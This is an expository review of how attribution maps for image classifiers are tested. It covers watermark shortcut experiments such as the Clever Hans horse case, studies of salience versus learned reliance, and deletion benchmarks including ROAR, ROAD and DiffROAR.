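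Integrated Gradients did best, but its results depended on how the last step combined the atoms' values. With one formula, it ranked every atom in the group above every other atom in all the test molecules for 11 of the 14 networks, but for only one network with another formula that led to the same yes-or-no decisions. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that detects its group reliably but makes Integrated Gradients spread the credit across the whole molecule. They claim only that the method's errors here can't be explained by the network having learned the wrong thing, not that trained networks behave this way.

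## Watermarked photographs: what the model learned and what stands out

A common claim about attribution maps is that they reveal when a classifier relies on the wrong thing. The best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Nobody can set the weights of a useful photograph classifier by hand, but researchers can test the claim by changing one feature of the training pictures and seeing whether the attributions change too.

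### The horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted mostly the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

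Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output or heatmap. But when the researchers grouped the network's heatmaps by similarity, they found that it used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that makes each picture square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

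The maps suggested what to edit, and the edits prove that the classifiers relied on the tag and the padding. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws a broader conclusion from the horse case, arguing that explanations help to detect such classifiers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark in a VGG-16 network trained on the same photographs, and takes this as confirmation that the network relied on it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) still calls the detection of shortcuts by attribution "well established".

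That conclusion needs a comparison with a model that doesn't rely on the watermark. If a map would highlight the watermark even then, the highlighting is weak evidence that the model used it. The 2019 paper has a partial comparison, since the neural network's map didn't highlight the watermark. But the two classifiers were of different kinds, and their maps were computed with different propagation rules, so either difference might explain why the maps differed.

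### Three training sets for the same network

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. The versions differed only in a pale, translucent logo with some text.

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
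- In the third version, no picture had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them all on new pictures of each kind. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
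| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did worse as soon as the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues then took 1,440 test pictures, made a marked and an unmarked copy of each, and computed attributions with five methods: DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients between a baseline and noisy copies of the input) and two forms of relevance propagation. These two were the ε-rule, which is the z-rule with a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. As controls, they used two "maps" that don't depend on the network, a Laplace edge filter and the picture itself.

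They measure relative importance, which is the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermarked area divided by the average over the whole picture. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a relative importance of 2 means that it gets about 24% of the total absolute score.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The researchers set out several reasons why a watermark might get a high score, each with its own prediction.

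| Reason | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It is informative about the class | Scores are clearly highest for the confounded networks |
| The network uses it to cancel noise | Scores for the balanced networks are well above those for networks trained without watermarks |
| It is new to the network | Scores are high only for networks trained without watermarks |
| It stands out (salience) | Scores are high for every network if the picture has a watermark, and training makes little difference |

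They also allowed for a mixture of these, or none of them. Only the first would justify using the maps to find shortcuts, and it corresponds to the statistical association property.

### Relative importance in the marked area

These are the averages for the marked pictures, taken over cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
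| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Picture itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the unmarked copies, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. For most methods, adding the watermark therefore raised the area's importance to roughly twice the average, whatever the network had learned. An edge filter with no access to the network gave about the same result as the balanced networks' maps. Placing the watermark at random positions made little difference.

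Across all three training sets, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause of the high scores.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because it pools marked and unmarked pictures, and most of the variation in that pool comes from the watermark itself. The published averages and standard errors imply that among marked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about a tenth of the variation for Integrated Gradients and a fifth for the αβ-rule. So the maps contain some information about what the network learned, but it is of little use to someone with one network and one map, who would have to decide whether a score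 of 1.8 is a warning when a harmless network gives 1.7.

The confounded networks' maps also missed the part of the shortcut that relies on the watermark's absence. When the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is evidence for "cat", so a map that tracked informativeness would also highlight the empty area. But on unmarked pictures, the confounded networks' scores for that area were no higher than those of networks trained without watermarks.

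Other methods may do better here, including Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues did not test. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On pictures without the square, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient map.

### Reversing the colour code

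A watermark can stand out because of its sharp edges or because its pixels have large values. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightest pixels encoded as 0 and the darkest as 1. This leaves the visible picture and the strength of its edges unchanged. The new networks were as accurate as the old ones.

The watermark still raised the importance of its area with DeConvNet and the αβ-rule, but now lowered it with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, even for networks that used the watermark as a shortcut. Integrated Gradients also gave the area lower scores for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible change for the networks trained without watermarks. A user looking for shortcuts would have reached opposite conclusions from two files of the same photograph.

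The methods whose results reversed all depend on how far a pixel's value is from zero, as the darkness detector showed for Integrated Gradients. The watermark was bright, so under the new code its values were close to zero and its scores shrank. For these methods, "salience" means a large stored value, and a different baseline might change the result. This doesn't explain the results for DeConvNet and the αβ-rule, whose scores rose under both codes and so seem to follow edges.

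A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained on the confounded version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, a much larger drop than with the watermark.

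Darkness and brightness were equally informative in the confounded training set, so a method that tracked informativeness would give lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures, but only for networks trained on that set. Four of the five methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, for every network. Only DeConvNet behaved as expected, showing no difference for the balanced and unaltered training sets and slightly higher scores for both dark and bright pictures for the confounded one.

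For the methods that multiply by the pixel's value, this result largely repeats the colour-code result, because a brighter picture has larger numbers in its lightness channel. It therefore adds less independent evidence than you might expect from a new dataset and a new feature.

### Whether the networks responded to the watermark

The highest scores in the watermark study came from networks whose training data contained no watermarks. Salience alone doesn't explain this, because all the networks were given the same marked pictures. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty may contribute. A simpler possibility is that the watermark actually affected these networks' outputs.

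The accuracy figures indicate that, on average, the watermark pushed the output of networks trained without watermarks towards "cat". These networks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures were marked. The watermark hides part of the picture, but this can explain little of the loss, because the balanced networks lost less than 0.01. On the confounded test, where most of the marked pictures show dogs, the AUROC fell further, to 0.85. If the watermark had raised the "dog" score, this arrangement would have improved the AUROC.

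An attribution that is faithful to the model should therefore give the watermark some importance in the networks trained without watermarks, and more than in those trained with balanced watermarks, which had learned to cope with it. All five methods did this. The difference between these two training conditions explained 10% to 33% of the variation in relative importance, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that attributions are largely independent of the model.

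The experiment gives good evidence that we cannot conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network learned to associate it with a class. It is much weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe what the networks compute. To test that, we would need to know how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added to a given picture, which the AUROC figures measure only indirectly.

### Absolute values, default settings and one type of network

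Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score because they wanted a measure of importance that didn't depend on the class. This can hide the difference they were looking for. Suppose a watermark raises two pixels from 0 to 1. One network gives these pixels weights of 3 and 3, so the watermark adds 6 to its "dog" score. Another gives them weights of 3 and −3, so the watermark has no effect. Gradient times input returns (3, 3) for the first network and (3, −3) for the second. The signed totals are 6 and 0, but the absolute totals are both 6. Training on balanced pictures can favor weights of the second kind. It is an open question whether the signed scores would have separated the real networks, but it would be easy to test.

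The researchers also left every method at its default settings. They point out that the methods' developers often recommend these settings and that using them keeps the study comparable with the 2019 one. They also argue that a method tuned to highlight known objects could miss features that nobody annotated. These are good reasons for testing the defaults, but the results don't show that the methods would fail with a better baseline.

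The 2026 experiment tested only small convolutional networks, not the Fisher vector classifier from the horse case. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for their neural network, whose map did not highlight the tag, and other rules for the Fisher vector classifier, whose map did. Clark and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that they used the same relevance propagation settings that led to the original finding. Their experiment challenges the general lesson that people took from the horse pictures, but not the original finding, which the edited pictures confirm.

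No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), published five months later, suggests that the choice of network matters a great deal. It accepts a map as evidence about causes only if the map beats the best trivial control under more than one kind of alteration. No attribution method met this standard for a detector that called 96 of 100 edited frames real, but most of the same methods met it for another detector.

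### Earlier tests with known and unknown signals

Attribution methods had done better in earlier experiments, partly because those experiments had no comparison network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and most of the 15 methods they tested produced maps that put a good deal of weight on the background.

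*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* objects to the answer key, which counted only the background as correct. Its researchers found that a network trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so highlighting an animal need not be a mistake. They avoided the problem by assigning the labels at random and then adding a mark to one class. Nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so an accurate network must be using the mark. They trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species with marks such as watermarks, blur and shifts in hue, and 70 reached over 95% accuracy. No method consistently gave the altered region nearly all of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of the attribution to regions that covered 40% of the picture.

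In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked for false alarms. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of pictures. They measured each network's reliance on this signal directly, as the share of pictures from other classes that it reclassified as the marked class when the signal was added to them. Networks above 85% counted as reliant and those below 10% as normal. They then used structural similarity, where 1 means identical, to compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

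| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, reliant network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps look almost as much like the tag when it hardly ever changes the network's answer as when it does so more often. This supports Clark and colleagues' conclusion where their own experiment is weakest, because here the researchers checked how the networks responded. The tag could still have changed the output slightly without changing the answer. On the X-rays, the maps differ more between the networks, so the strength of the effect depends on the data.

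The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. If the signal is unknown, the user may also have no picture that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case by comparing the two kinds of network on unmarked X-rays. The maps had a similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but a user with only one network would have no second set of maps for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown signals, but it also compares explanations from affected and clean networks.

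The maps helped people little in either study by Adebayo and colleagues. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether a company should sell a classifier. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients, and some participants still recommended it. In the 2022 study, 200 participants rated a dog-breed classifier that relied on an added signal. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 3 whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. Only participants who had both a warning and scores from TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, rejected the classifier.

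### Retraining with the feature's role changed

The watermark study's design works for any feature a researcher can add to the data, and the other experiments suggest some improvements.

1. Make several copies of the training data. The feature should predict the label in one, be present but uninformative in another, and be absent from a third.
2. Train several networks on each copy from different random starts.
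3. Add the feature to new inputs and record how much each network's output changes. This measures reliance without using an attribution method.
4. Compute attributions for the same inputs with and without the feature. Keep the signs, and include an edge filter and the raw input as controls.
5. Check whether the attribution to the feature rises and falls with the measured reliance, and whether it does so by more than the variation between random starts.

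If the scores follow the measured reliance but not the feature's role in training, the method may reflect the model accurately but still be unsuitable for finding shortcuts. If they follow neither and resemble the edge filter's scores, the map mostly reflects the image rather than the model. Retraining with the values reversed and repeating the last two steps shows whether the result depends on the encoding.

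Using more than three versions of the data makes the test more sensitive. Yang pasted a dog into every picture of some scene classes and varied the number of classes from one to all ten. When only bamboo forests had the dog, removing it lowered the network's accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had the dog, removing it lowered the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A good method should therefore give the dog less importance as more classes contain it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) applies the same idea to a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%, and correlates the attributions with a gap in accuracy that measures how much the network relies on the shortcut.

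*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a method that passes a test of this kind. The method traces an error back to regions of the training pictures. As an added patch became more common in training, a larger share of the method's top pixels fell on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) deals with the noise in single maps by dividing pictures into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance, and comparing the rankings between networks over a whole dataset.

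All of this requires a suspected feature and the means to retrain. A user who has only the finished network can still remove the highlighted feature from one picture, add it to another, and see whether the predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the sports car.

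## Removing the highlighted features and retraining

Removing a watermark from a picture shows whether a network relied on it. Researchers use the same idea to evaluate attribution methods, because it doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. They delete the features with the highest scores, usually by replacing them with a constant such as the average colour, and measure how far the network's output or accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour. The patch test on VGG-16, where PatternAttribution did best, worked this way. Some versions delete the lowest-scoring features first, and then a slow fall is better.

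However, the network was never trained on inputs with deleted features. The networks g and h from the discussion of Integrated Gradients agree on every real input, but deleting x₂ at (1, 1) by setting it to 0 lowers g's output from 1 to 0.5 and raises h's from 1 to 4.5.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

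### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
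4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and with pixels chosen at random.

A lower accuracy means a better attribution method. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
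| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

(SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance.)

This result was surprising in 2018 because three popular methods appeared to do worse than picking features at random. Later studies attributed much of that poor performance to the test itself.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features to justify retraining. All the features contain the same strong noise in different amounts, and only four also contain the signal. The researchers deleted the 12 features without signal first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they concluded that the ordinary deletion test gives a bad ranking a good score. With retraining, accuracy stayed steady until they began deleting the features with signal.

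But the 12 features are suppressor variables. The first model uses them to cancel noise, so deleting them breaks it. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the other four features alone. In this case the ordinary test measured how much the first model relied on the 12 features, while ROAR measured whether the remaining data were enough to train a new one.

### Two identical features

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and their shared value is the label. The two classes are equally common. The trained model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Deleting a feature sets it to 0.

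| Deleted | Accuracy of the first model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

For the first model, the attribution (1, 0) is correct and (0, 1) is wrong. The ordinary test distinguishes them, but ROAR gives both the same result because a new model can learn to use whichever copy is left.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy is removed. The drop would show that copies exist, but not which of them the first model used. Photographs usually contain such copies, as the 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels suggests.

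### What the shape of the hole gives away

Retraining also lets a network learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the method a poor score even though it highlighted the right pixels.

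To measure how well the locations of deleted pixels alone predict an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record those locations and contain no image. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

When the least relevant pixels are removed first, the leak raises a method's score, because high accuracy then counts as success. The version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input was the worst of four variants in one removal order and the best in the other. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01.

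Rong and colleagues made the missing pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. The correlation between the two orders rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The resulting test, ROAD, is still in use, and Kim and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison of integration paths.

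The mask's shape can still affect ROAD results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred attribution maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring a map without using the network can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

This may not discredit the tests, because smoothing can make a noisy estimate more accurate even while it discards information. Another of their comparisons is a stronger objection. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 62% after they deleted a random scatter of 90% of the pixels, but 5% after they deleted one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice depends on the network. The scattered pixels that remain reveal much of what is missing around them, while deleting a solid block leaves no such clues. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared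 and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

### The assumption behind ROAR's poor scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why ROAR ranks well-founded methods below chance. They identify an implicit assumption that once the features most important to the model are removed, almost no information about the class remains. This assumption requires the model to have used every informative feature, and it fails if the model has missed some or if features duplicate one another.

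ROAR also fails because of negative scores. Suppose collars appear in 40 of 100 cat pictures and 80 of 100 dog pictures. The network uses collars as evidence for "dog", so they get positive scores in explanations of "dog" and negative scores in explanations of "cat". ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, which removes the collars from the dog pictures and leaves them in the cat pictures. A third of the pictures with collars showed cats before the deletion, and all of them do afterwards, so a retrained network can recognise cats by their collars.

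Cai and colleagues add that a negative score is not necessarily an error, even on the object itself. For example, if a feature raises the "cat" logit by 1 and the "dog" logit by 2, it lowers the probability of "cat".

One correction is to delete features by the absolute size of their scores, which also removes strong negative evidence. The other reverses the test by keeping the highest-scoring features, deleting the rest and retraining. High accuracy then means the method found useful features, though not necessarily all of them. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives the accuracies with 90% of the features deleted.

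| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, keep and retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

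Integrated Gradients ranks first on all three datasets, up from last on the digits, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. All three methods now beat random selection.

Retraining only the network's last layer takes less compute. It also keeps the test closer to the network that the attributions were computed for, because the earlier layers can't learn to use new features. Cai and colleagues used this version on ImageNet and measured the gap between keeping the most relevant features and deleting them. Integrated Gradients did better than SmoothGrad on a ResNet-50 (21.5 against 9.6) but worse on the transformer Swin (3.3 against 14.4), so the corrected test doesn't rank the methods the same way on all networks.

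The argument about negative scores is convincing, but it explains only part of the 2018 results. Hooker and colleagues had also tried squaring the scores of the basic methods, which ranks features in the same order as taking absolute values. Squaring lifted these methods only slightly above random deletion, and they still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared.

There are also reasons to doubt the new ranking. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theory, and they treat its win as support for the test. They fill the deleted pixels with the value that Integrated Gradients uses as its baseline, arguing that an explanation only makes sense relative to the baseline it uses to represent missing features. That is reasonable, but it favours methods that share the baseline. A constant fill also leaves the mask visible. On the digits, the remaining pixels could trace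 the outline of the number, so the 99% accuracy may come partly from the leak that Rong and colleagues described, which raises scores when pixels are deleted in this order.

### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had used retraining for a narrower question: whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for telling classes apart than pixels with small ones. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, and defined

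DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%,

where both accuracies come from retrained networks. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones.

Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%. With k at 20%, three other ordinary networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while their adversarially trained versions scored about 15. The gradients of ordinary networks were sometimes informative. On photographs of house numbers, a small fully connected network had positive scores at every level of k, though adversarial training improved these too. For one such network, accuracy was about 40 points higher with the top 5% of pixels than with the bottom 5%.

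Retraining affected some of these conclusions. When Shah and colleagues skipped it, both ordinary and adversarially trained fully connected networks had positive scores. They also acknowledge that DiffROAR, like ROAR, assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. The example with two identical features violates this assumption.

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images. They report 99.99% accuracy for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction.

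Even so, the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the researchers put the digit on top in every image and trained new networks, the ordinary gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion showed the same effect.

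A simpler dataset shows how it arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. A network can classify every input by adding up the first five numbers, and its gradient is then 1 for all five, including the four that are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can reach the same kind of solution, with equally large gradients at every position where the 1 or −1 might occur.

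This gradient is correct in that the output would change if someone wrote a 1 into an empty position. It is misleading only when used to identify which part of this input produced the output. Here, multiplying the gradient by the input would give the correct part, because the empty positions contain 0. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block contains a drawing, so multiplying by the input would not remove its score.

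### When deletion changes almost nothing

Newer networks can make deletion tests fail in the opposite way. Faithfulness Correlation deletes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total score with the change in the output. Nishankar and colleagues used it when comparing HiLRP with other methods. The results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method they could test, including methods that located the objects accurately. Their explanation is that these transformers are so robust to missing patches that masking an important region barely changes the prediction.

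The ResNet-50 was so sensitive to missing parts of an image that even random deletion ruined its accuracy, whereas these transformers are barely affected. In both cases, the test reveals little about the map. Nishankar and colleagues prefer to measure agreement with Shapley values for image segments, but this doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because calculating those values also requires running the network on images with segments missing.

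A deletion score without retraining can show how one network responds to one kind of damage, which a developer needs to know if a sensor might fail in that way. With retraining, if new networks trained equally well are much less accurate than the original without the deleted pixels, the original must have used at least some of them. The same reasoning applies to the random rectangle in the bird photographs, so a large fall in accuracy doesn't show that the attribution method ranked the pixels correctly. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may have ignored the pixels, or the new one may have found the same information elsewhere.

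Scattered random pixels are a poor control for comparing methods because they differ from most attribution masks in shape as well as content. A better control is the method's own mask from a different image, which has a similar shape and smoothness. If removing the pixels in that mask lowers accuracy as much as removing those in the image's own mask, the method's score depends little on what it found in the image.
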